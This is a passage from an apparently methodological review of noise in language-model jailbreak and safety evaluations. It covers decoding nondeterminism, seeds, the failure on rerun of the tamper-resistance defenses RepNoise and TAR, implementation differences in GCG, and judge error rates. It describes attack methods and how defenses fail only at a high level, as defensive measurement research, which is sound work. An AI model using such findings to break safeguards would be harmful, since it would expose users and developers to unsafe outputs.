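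*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), another test of agents, repeated 155 cases three times and found a fairly stable overall success rate. In 16 of its 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs. This suggests that rerunning such a benchmark changes its score little, but three runs on the same cases don't measure how much the score would change with other cases.

Conclusions about individual requests are much less reliable than conclusions about overall rates. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared one greedy response to each request from three target models and found that at least one model reacted differently from the others on 64% of requests. It then sampled five responses per request and found that sampling noise alone would produce about 85% of that disagreement. The study's main result, about a ranking over all requests, barely changed with the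 new responses. A list of requests on which model A failed and model B did not may therefore be mostly chance, even if the two overall rates are sound.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

In Larsen's study, the same request often got different responses at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

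The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes many long sums for each token, and a tiny difference is enough to reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts can diverge completely.

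Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies batching as the main reason that the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, changes between runs. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user who sends the same request twice can get two different answers. For ordinary text generation, the post rejects the common explanation that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same calculation on the same hardware gives exactly the same result.

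In the lab's test, a large Qwen model answered the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued one way and 8 another. With calculation routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, these routines increased the time for 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed makes the random draws repeatable but not the arithmetic.

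Hardware and number formats also affect measured accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 configurations that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of one model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation across configurations of 9 points on a set of 30 competition math problems and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The 9-point result was for a common 16-bit number format, and the variation on the 30 problems disappeared with a 32-bit format. Models that did not write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on those 30 problems. Long responses give small errors more opportunities to change the answer, and on a set of 30 problems each changed answer shifts accuracy by more than 3 points.

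These were tests of mathematics and programming, so they don't show how often a refusal turns into a harmful answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied that at temperature 0. On three small models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels. One reviewer read 63 of the affected cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate of changes ranged from 0 to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had changed, 22 changed again with the standard software and none with the batch-independent routines.

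Kadadekar's rates are far below the 5 to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0. Part of the gap arises because Larsen's study counted any change among five responses, which corresponds to roughly 2 to 6% between two responses. It also used three labels, a judge that itself varied, and many borderline requests about copyright. Neither study suggests that batching alone would move a success rate by many points, at least on models that give short answers. But a rerun may not reproduce the results exactly, and two labs with the same model, requests and settings can disagree on individual cases.

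### What greedy decoding can hide

Beyer and colleagues report in *Position* that greedy decoding is the dominant setup in jailbreak research. They object that deployed chatbots usually sample their responses, and that an attack prompt that works under greedy decoding may fail when the model samples. Greedy decoding also rules out averaging over several responses, since every repeat is the same apart from small numerical differences.

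Greedy decoding replaces each request's probability of compliance with a 0 or a 1 rather than simply removing response noise. Suppose a model begins its answer to a request with a refusal 60% of the time and with compliance 40% of the time, and then continues as it began. Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses, so the request counts as safe, although four in ten users who ask would get the harmful answer. If the percentages were reversed, the model would always comply, and greedy decoding would overstate the one-shot rate.

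The evidence is mixed on which error is more common. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, drew 1,024 responses per request from three small models, using the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench, and found that greedy decoding understated the harmfulness of all three. In Larsen's study, by contrast, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, where it occurred in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests the models may have written less coherent answers at that temperature.

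Scholten and colleagues also compute an upper limit on the chance that the next response is harmful. If none of 1,024 sampled responses is harmful, that chance is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. After a single sampled refusal, the limit is 95%, which is almost uninformative. A refusal from greedy decoding gives no such limit, because it isn't a random draw from the responses that users would see.

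A model that refuses a request under greedy decoding can still give a harmful response when sampled, and the risk grows with the number of samples. Angell and colleagues gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without a jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B had the same greedy rate but reached 63.9% with sampling, about 10 points lower than Llama. Olmo 3 7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

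These are best-of-10,000 rates, so the increase from 1.6% to 74.0% does not measure how far greedy decoding understates the one-shot rate. With so many responses per request, rare false positives by the judge could also explain part of the increase.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, and smaller samples often miss the rarest harmful responses, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from a version of the model altered to give harmful ones more often, then weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The weighting corrects for the alteration on average, and the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Because the method estimates a probability for each request, researchers can calculate both the one-shot rate and the best-of-K rate from the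 same responses.

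## Rerunning the training of a defense or the search for an attack

Repeated responses show how one trained model reacts to fixed inputs. Many papers claim more broadly that a training recipe produces safer models or that a search procedure finds stronger attacks. Training-run noise and attack-search noise also affect the evidence for these claims, and testing more requests does not average them out.

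### What a seed changes

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, so most starting values are the same in every run. The seed still fixes several choices:

- the starting values of any newly added layers
- the order of the training examples, which matters because each step builds on the weights that the previous steps left behind
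- the parts of the network that dropout switches off (dropout disables a random selection of units at each step, so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them).

Attack searches make random choices too. GCG starts from some text, samples possible changes to it and keeps the promising ones. PAIR samples its attack prompts from a second language model. Malicious fine-tuning is a training run, so its result depends on the order of the attacker's data. In all three, an early difference between two runs can lead to very different results.

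### Earlier studies of ordinary training

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how random seeds affect the results of fine-tuning BERT, a language model with 340 million weights. They used one seed for the starting values of the final layer, which held only 2,048 weights, and another for the data order. They trained a model for every combination of the two seeds, with 25 × 25 runs on each of three small tasks and 15 × 15 on a larger one, or 2,100 runs in total.

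On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs. The test had 277 examples, so at 70% accuracy the standard error from sampling the test examples is only 2.8 points. On a task about the sentiment of movie reviews, the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points, smaller than the standard error of about 0.7. Much of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer.

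On RTE, fixing either the seed for starting values or the seed for data order reduced the standard deviation only from 6.9 to 6.6 or 6.7 points, so most of the variation came from particular combinations of the two. The best run reached 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model, with no change in method.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues compared more sources of variation on five tasks, including image recognition and language. They varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the data order and repeating the automated search for good training settings each caused about as much as the starting weights.

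They then simulated comparisons in which a method counted as better if its lead was at least as large as a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this rule produced a winner in about 10% of cases with no real difference and missed about 75% of the meaningful differences.

### Why a fixed seed hides the variation

Fixing every random choice reduces the spread between reruns to zero, but the result is still one draw from all those the recipe could have produced. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the average of *k* runs that share some of their random choices:

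variance of the average = *v*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *ρ* × *v*

Here *v* is the variance of a single run, and *ρ* is the correlation that the shared choices create between runs. Only the first term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

For example, suppose a defense's measured success rate under attack has a standard deviation of 4 points from the training seed and 2 points from response noise, so *v* is 4² + 2² = 20. A team that trains one model and evaluates it ten times uses the same training seed in all ten runs, so *ρ* is 16/20 = 0.8. The ten results have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so their average seems to have a standard error of 0.6 points. But as an estimate for the recipe, the average has a standard error of √(2 + 14.4), or 4.0 points. Training ten models with different seeds and evaluating each once would reduce it to 1.4 points.

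Using the same seed for two methods does not make the comparison fair, because a data order that happens to help one method may harm the other.

### Measurements on safety training

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general instruction datasets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, two models trained the same way with different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

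Five draws from a normal distribution have an expected range of 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If outcomes on the 440 requests varied independently from run to run, the standard deviation would be at most 2 points and the expected range at most 4.6. The gap is about twice that, which suggests that outcomes on many requests shift together. However, this gap is the widest among 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and temperature, so 4 points is probably near the upper end for this experiment.

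The main finding was that fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful, an effect much larger than this noise. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but this effect was smaller, and the ranges overlapped so much that a study with one seed might have found the opposite.

Some newer papers on defenses report several training seeds. *DACE* (2026) compares its safety training with a rival method, MAGIC, using three seeds for each. On one set of adversarial requests, the average success rates differed by 12.83 points, and the standard deviations between seeds were 1.55 and 0.70. The standard error of the difference is √(1.55²/3 + 0.70²/3), or 0.98 points, so the difference is 13 standard errors. *DACE* also reports smaller differences in compliance with harmless requests and in instruction following, and treats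 the ranking of the two methods on those measures as noise.

Three runs estimate the standard deviation only roughly. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to six times it. With five runs, the interval is still 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. The 12.83-point gap would be about 2 standard errors even if both true standard deviations were six times the observed ones, but few published gaps are that large relative to their observed standard deviations.

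A small spread between seeds also doesn't show that a result would hold for other requests. In *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), a defense called FoodGuard scored 100% against one attack with all three training seeds, so its standard deviation was zero. The paper notes that its standard deviations describe variation between training seeds, not uncertainty about a new test set.

Both kinds of uncertainty matter for a claim about a recipe. With *n* requests and R trained models, each giving one response per request, the standard error is approximately

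SE = √( training-run variance/R + prompt variance/*n* + response variance/(*n*R) )

The next table uses a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs, and the prompt variance of 0.16 and response variance of 0.05 from the previous section's example.

| Trained models | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 500 | 2.6 points |
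| 1 | unlimited | 4.0 points |

The main objection to running more seeds is that it takes more compute. Fraser and colleagues describe a choice between one run on each of five models and five runs on one model. Using five models better tests whether a recipe works widely, and averaging over them also reduces training-run noise. But with only one run per model, a reader can't tell whether a poor result on one of them came from the recipe or from an unlucky seed.

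Seeds also matter before safety training begins. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. As its title indicates, models trained the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Rerunning only the fine-tuning cannot reveal differences that come from pretraining.

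### Two defenses that failed on a rerun

The clearest case of seeds changing a conclusion about safety is in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper reexamines two defenses for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. RepNoise trains a model to replace its internal representations of harmful content with noise. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) removes hazardous knowledge and then trains the model to resist attempts to restore it.

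The official code for testing RepNoise presented the attacker's training data in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so the test had no randomness. Qi and colleagues kept the same released model, code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, but shuffled the data and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates (the sizes of the training steps), the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack. With shuffling turned off, the code reproduced the published results.

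For TAR, they repeated three fine-tuning attacks from the original paper with five seeds each. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The defended model scored about 25% before the attacks. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. These results were within the range of the reruns, but for each attack the highest of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the original model without TAR. Even on a test of 50 questions, a rise from 25% to 60% would be almost four standard errors.

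The original numbers were therefore accurate for single runs, but they did not support the conclusion that the defenses would hold. If each run of an attack has a 40% chance of breaking a defense, a single run will make the defense look secure 60% of the time. Five runs will include at least one success 92% of the time. If all five runs fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of success per run is still 45%. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 failures in a row. These limits matter because an attacker can rerun the fine-tuning and keep the best result.

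These seeds vary only the attacker's training. The experiments used one released model for each defense, so they don't measure how much a defense's strength would vary if its developers retrained it.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, later tested TAR and six other defenses, each on three base models. They searched over 40 configurations of each attack and reported the most harmful result that largely preserved the model's general ability. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, and on the other two models it had no effect. The search varied the attack's settings, so it does not isolate the effect of seeds. It also does not remove the noise from training the defense. With only one defended model per method and base model, an improvement of 0.06 could come from a lucky training run.

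### Whether rankings survive a change of seed

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four jailbreak attacks with five seeds each: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (a tree-search method related to PAIR), and the multi-turn attack Crescendo. In most configurations, the highest and lowest success rates across seeds differed by at most 20 points. The difference was 50 points in one configuration, Best-of-N scored by the larger of two judges. The order of the configurations stayed the same, so they conclude that papers don't need to report attack seeds for qualitative comparisons. For absolute rates, they recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

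The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so each changed outcome moved a rate by 10 points. If every prompt had an independent 50% chance of success in each run, the highest and lowest rates among five runs would differ by about 37 points on average, and by 50 or more about a quarter of the time. Even the widest spread could therefore be due to chance, and does not show that some searches were consistently better than others. The paper's appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts instead of ten, which would make them far too narrow. The prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviors.

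The small prompt set also weakens the evidence for the advice about rankings. All five seeds used the same prompts, so a stable order across seeds doesn't show that the order would hold on other prompts. If two attacks have true success rates of 80% and 70%, the weaker one will score higher in 22% of single runs on ten independent prompts, and the two will tie in 18%.

With 100 prompts, the chance of ranking the attacks in the wrong order falls to about 5% if each attack's search is equally successful every time it is run. If each attack's success rate also varies by 5 points between searches, the chance rises to about 14%, and it remains near 9% even with 1,000 prompts. Repeating the searches with different seeds would reveal this variation, but adding prompts would not.

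*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) contains an example of a reversal. The paper introduces an attack that disturbs a model's internal activations and reports two success rates, called MASR and PASR. MASR hardly changed with the seed. PASR changed as follows for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after instruction training:

| Seed | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
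|---|---|---|
| 42 | 66% | 42% |
| 45 | 60% | 56% |
| 48 | 55% | 65% |
| Average | 60% | 54% |

The base model looks much more vulnerable with seed 42, which the paper uses for its main results, but less vulnerable with seed 48. The average difference is 6 points, with a standard error of about 7, so three seeds do not establish which model is more vulnerable. The paper nevertheless describes the variation as not substantial.

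Some papers report results over several seeds but rerun only part of the method. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator that produces attack texts, and reports a success rate of 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds. The paper states that all five runs used the same generator and differed only in the sampling from it. A newly trained generator might do better or worse. The success rate is also so close to 100% that it had little room to vary.

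Leaving out seeds is therefore reasonable only when the gap is much larger than the spread between searches. A researcher can know this only by measuring the spread. The advice is also untested for GCG, which Monteuuis and colleagues did not include.

### Success on every trial

Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack prompt as successful only if all *k* repeated evaluations give a harmful verdict. The measured rates were 12 to 24 points lower with *k* = 10 than with *k* = 1. They describe this as correcting an upward bias in the usual rate, but a single evaluation has no upward bias as an estimate of how often one evaluation gives a harmful verdict. The stricter rule estimates how often all *k* evaluations do.

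If a prompt gets a harmful verdict with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *k* harmful verdicts in a row is *p*^*k*. The rate for a set of prompts is the average of *p*^*k* over the set (derived in the paper's appendix). If *p* = 0.9 for every prompt, the rate is 90% for a single trial but 35% for ten out of ten. As *k* grows, the rate approaches the share of prompts with *p* = 1.

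The stricter rate is useful for measuring how reliably an attack works. It is a poor measure of risk when one harmful response is enough, and it excludes a harmful response if the judge misses it in even one of ten verdicts. The estimate also still depends on chance. On 100 prompts, the standard error is 3.0 points for the rate of 90% and 4.8 points for the rate of 35%. A researcher can average the ten verdicts to reduce noise without changing the estimand.

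### Seeds and differences in implementation

Two teams can also get different results from the same attack because they implement it differently. Beyer and colleagues tested this in *Position* by running six versions of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 HarmBench requests. They counted the attack as successful on a request if it worked at any step of the search. The versions differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the chat template, the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. One version omitted the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

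The last column gives each difference from the reference version in standard errors, using the formula for separate samples:

| Version | Success rate | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% | | |
| Different chat template | 85% | +8 | 1.4 |
| Different filter for candidate texts | 78% | +1 | 0.2 |
| More characters allowed | 73% | −4 | 0.7 |
| Model stored with 8-bit numbers | 71% | −6 | 1.0 |
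| No system prompt | 47% | −30 | 4.6 |

Beyer and colleagues emphasize the range from 71% to 85% among the five versions with a system prompt. That 14-point gap is 2.4 standard errors, which would be significant for two versions chosen in advance. But it is the widest of ten possible gaps, and a joint test of all five rates gives a p-value of 0.16, so sampling error could account for the differences. Because all versions used the same requests, a paired comparison might still detect some differences, but only repeated searches could separate them from noise in the attack search. The result for the version without a system prompt is harder to explain by sampling error, because its rate is 3.6 standard errors below the lowest of the other five.

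Programming errors can have an equally large effect. In a second test on 100 HarmBench requests, this time against Llama 2 7B, Beyer and colleagues compared a correct version of GCG with one that mishandled an invisible spacing token. The correct version had a success rate of 91% and the faulty one 63%, a gap of 5 standard errors. A defense tested only with the faulty version would look much stronger than it is.

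Qi and colleagues also found that, separately from the seeds, the implementation of the attacks affected the results. They repeated the attacks on RepNoise and TAR with different fine-tuning code but the same nominal settings. With the new code, the attacks were more successful and more consistent, and the model defended with RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

Averaging over seeds does not correct such differences. If a paper compares its own attack with a rate copied from another publication, the gap includes the effects of both programs. Rerunning the older attack in the same setup removes many of these differences if the new implementation is sound. Comparing the rerun's rate with the published one can expose a faulty implementation, but only if the two rates differ by more than their combined noise.

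## Errors of the judge

Averaging several verdicts on the same response reduces judge noise but not judge bias. If a judge labels every crime story harmful, the average of ten verdicts on a harmless crime story will still be wrong.

### From error rates to the measured rate

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Let *a* be the true success rate, so that a share *a* of all responses is harmful and a share 1 − *a* is harmless. The judge labels a fraction TPR of the first group and a fraction FPR of the second as harmful, which gives

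expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for their example of two models with the same true rate and the same judge accuracy but different measured rates. Their figures imply the following error rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
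| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

A paper that reports only the judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a comparison is fair.

If the error rates are the same for both methods, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

With the error rates for model B, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 12. If the judge's error rates are the same for both conditions being compared, a true difference becomes harder to detect but is not reversed, as long as TPR is larger than FPR. If the error rates differ between conditions, they can create a difference where none exists or reverse a true one.

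The direction of a judge's bias depends on the true attack success rate, *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false alarms and misses cancel when *a* equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), where FPR is the judge's false positive rate and TPR is its true positive rate. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, they cancel at a true rate of 75%. The judge overstates rates below 75% and understates rates above it. False alarms are therefore the main concern with well-defended models. If attacks succeeded on 5% of requests, the measured rate would be 33%.

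### Errors that depend on the attack or the model

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases in which a judge's errors vary between models or attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both of their judges often labeled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Mei and colleagues found that some invented or confused answers trigger false alarms. Attacks that add nonsensical text to a request may produce more such answers, which would inflate their measured success rate relative to attacks written in ordinary language.

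In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues had two common judges score the same 5,269,564 responses, which came from running 10 attacks on 25 models with the 300 HarmBench requests that do not concern copyright. The judges were HarmBench's classifier, based on Llama 2 13B, and StrongREJECT's, based on Gemma 2B. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the judges varied, with biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, so it affected comparisons more than a constant gap would have. It differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. With 300 requests, the standard error of a success rate is at most 2.9 points, so sampling error does not explain differences of this size.

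The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate. It also counted a request as broken if the judge labeled any of the attack's intermediate attempts harmful, so the judges may disagree much less on single responses than on requests.

### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human raters. The researchers ran five attacks, including unmodified requests, on four models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The raters looked for compliance and did not require the harmful instructions to work. In a review of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired raters on 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

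The study then tested four judges on 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless within each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to unmodified requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27B Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not help much. One judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

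These figures come from unusually hard cases. To save labeling effort, the study showed people only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already labeled harmful, which removed most plain refusals. An ordinary evaluation includes those refusals, and judges usually label them correctly, so the finding that judges are right only half the time does not extend to all responses. But when one judge labels an attack successful, a second judge may be little help in checking that label.

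By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22% (the paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong counts). Precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, depends on how common harmful responses are. If half of all responses are harmful, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3% has a precision of 97%. If one response in 100 is harmful, the same judge has a precision of 23%. Low precision is a particular problem for Best-of-N jailbreaking, because most of its many attempts produce harmless responses. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

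Judges do much better on easier material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges with different instructions, rating scales and amounts of reasoning. When the judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7, their average ratings across all designs differed from human averages by only 0.11 points. When they judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, they were right 96.5% of the time on average. None of these tasks involved jailbreaks, and in the exam task the judges were given the correct answer. The high accuracy on that task is also partly built in, because for 553 of the 600 questions the reference label was the verdict on which at least 90% of the judge designs agreed.

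The kind of error varied even when accuracy did not. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. This share fell from 81.3% with brief instructions to 52.4% with detailed ones. That change would lower the measured rate of correct answers by only about 2 points for a judge that errs on 3.5% of items, but by about 12 points for one that errs on 20%, as in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues. On the 47 most ambiguous questions, replacing only the judge model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on average.

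The two studies are therefore compatible. Judges agree with people and with one another on clear cases, but much less on the borderline responses that attacks often produce. The effect on a success rate depends on how many borderline responses the evaluation contains, which may differ between attacks.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

A researcher who picks one judge and one set of judging instructions has in effect drawn a sample of one from the judges and instructions that would have been reasonable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats this choice as a further source of variance. The approach, called total evaluation error, estimates how much the requests, judges, instructions and repeated verdicts each contribute. In simplified form, for *n* requests, M judges and V versions of the instructions,

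variance of the average = request variance/*n* + judge variance/M + instruction variance/V + interactions

The interactions include a judge being strict about some responses and lenient about others. The ordinary standard error covers only the variance that shrinks as the number of requests, *n*, grows. With a single judge, it therefore omits the judge variance, which stays the same however many requests the researcher adds.

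Suppose that the measured rate is near 50% and that equally reasonable judges differ from one another with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring the other terms gives:

| Requests | Ordinary standard error | Full standard error, one judge | Actual coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Full standard error, four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 83% | 5.6 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 62% | 3.5 |
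| 2,000 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 33% | 2.7 |

Coverage is the share of confidence intervals that contain the average over all reasonable judges. It falls as comparisons are added because the interval narrows around the rate that one particular judge would give. Messing found the same pattern using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For intervals based on one judge and one version of the instructions, coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000.

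In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the full ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval built from the ordinary standard error would have 64% coverage when that error is 53% smaller and 44% when it is 70% smaller. A result that appeared to be 2 standard errors from zero would be only 0.6 to 0.9 full standard errors away.

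The safety application used 141 responses from four models to prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions alone and repeated verdicts from the same judge each contributed less than 0.5%, so asking one judge again would barely have made the average more precise. Using three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while the largest design would cut it by only a further 5% at 120 times the cost.

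These figures do not apply directly to a comparison of two attacks. If the same judge scores both and is equally lenient towards both, much of its leniency cancels in the difference, and the full standard error above would be too large. If the judge is more lenient towards one, the error remains. Messing's analysis does not include a term for judges that treat the tested models differently, although that term matters most for a ranking. The method also measures only how much judges disagree, so three judges that make the same mistake would appear precise.

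### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, publish the error rates of their judge, which papers on jailbreaks rarely do. They tested eight models with public weights on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. They sent each request as written and then in versions produced by jailbreak attacks, and they analyzed 11 of the attacks. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

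Their judge combines several language models. It first checks for a refusal, then decodes the response if necessary, and finally scores how far the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. Against human labels, this judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and labeled 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. It was the best-balanced of the candidates, and the team had deliberately favored a low rate of misses. Because they also used the labeled responses to choose the judge, its error rates on new responses could be higher. For the earlier version 0.5, MLCommons had described the judge's error rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

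By the formula above, a judge with an FPR of 37.9% and a TPR of 83.6% should label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe, even if every response is safe. The measured rates of 11.08% and 18.65% are far below that minimum, so these error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than the typical benchmark response. They came from only 15 requests, combined with 10 attacks and 12 models. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown.

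This uncertainty also affects the difference of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues state that responses to jailbreaks are much harder to judge than responses to ordinary requests, and they consider judge errors one possible explanation for the three models that appeared safer under attack than without it. If most responses were safe, an FPR about 8 points higher under attack would produce the whole 7.57-point difference without any additional harm. Explaining the gap for the three smaller models, about 21 points on average, would require a much larger change in the FPR.

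The benchmark grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues expect this to absorb part of the error common to all models, but division does not remove false alarms. Suppose that a model and the reference have true unsafe rates of 15% and 5%, and that the judge has a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 10% on both. The true ratio is 3, which is graded "Poor", but the measured rates would be 21.0% and 13.7%, giving a ratio of 1.5 and a grade of "Fair".

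Maple and colleagues call the benchmark a design study, a first run to estimate how much each part of the process contributes to the variance. They publish the judge's error rates and some results on human agreement, but not those variance estimates. Nine people labeled the same 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two underlying scores. One person labeled the rest of the 859 responses. The labels appeared to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person labeling it, so the team plans to label responses from more models. The team also withheld each model's results by category of harm because it could not calculate margins of error that included the judge's uncertainty.

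### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* removes the bias:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model B in the first example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. In practice, researchers have to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. For *n* judged responses with a measured rate *r*, plus *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful labeled responses, it is

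[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The last two terms in the brackets come from the labels, and the division enlarges everything when TPR and FPR are close together.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's rate and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the responses that have both. The next table compares both methods with using only the human labels. It assumes a true rate of 50%, 400 judged responses, and 100 further responses with human labels, half of them harmful.

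| Judge | Correction by error rates | Correction by average difference | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, FPR 5% | 3.7 points | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| TPR 90%, FPR 30% | 7.6 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
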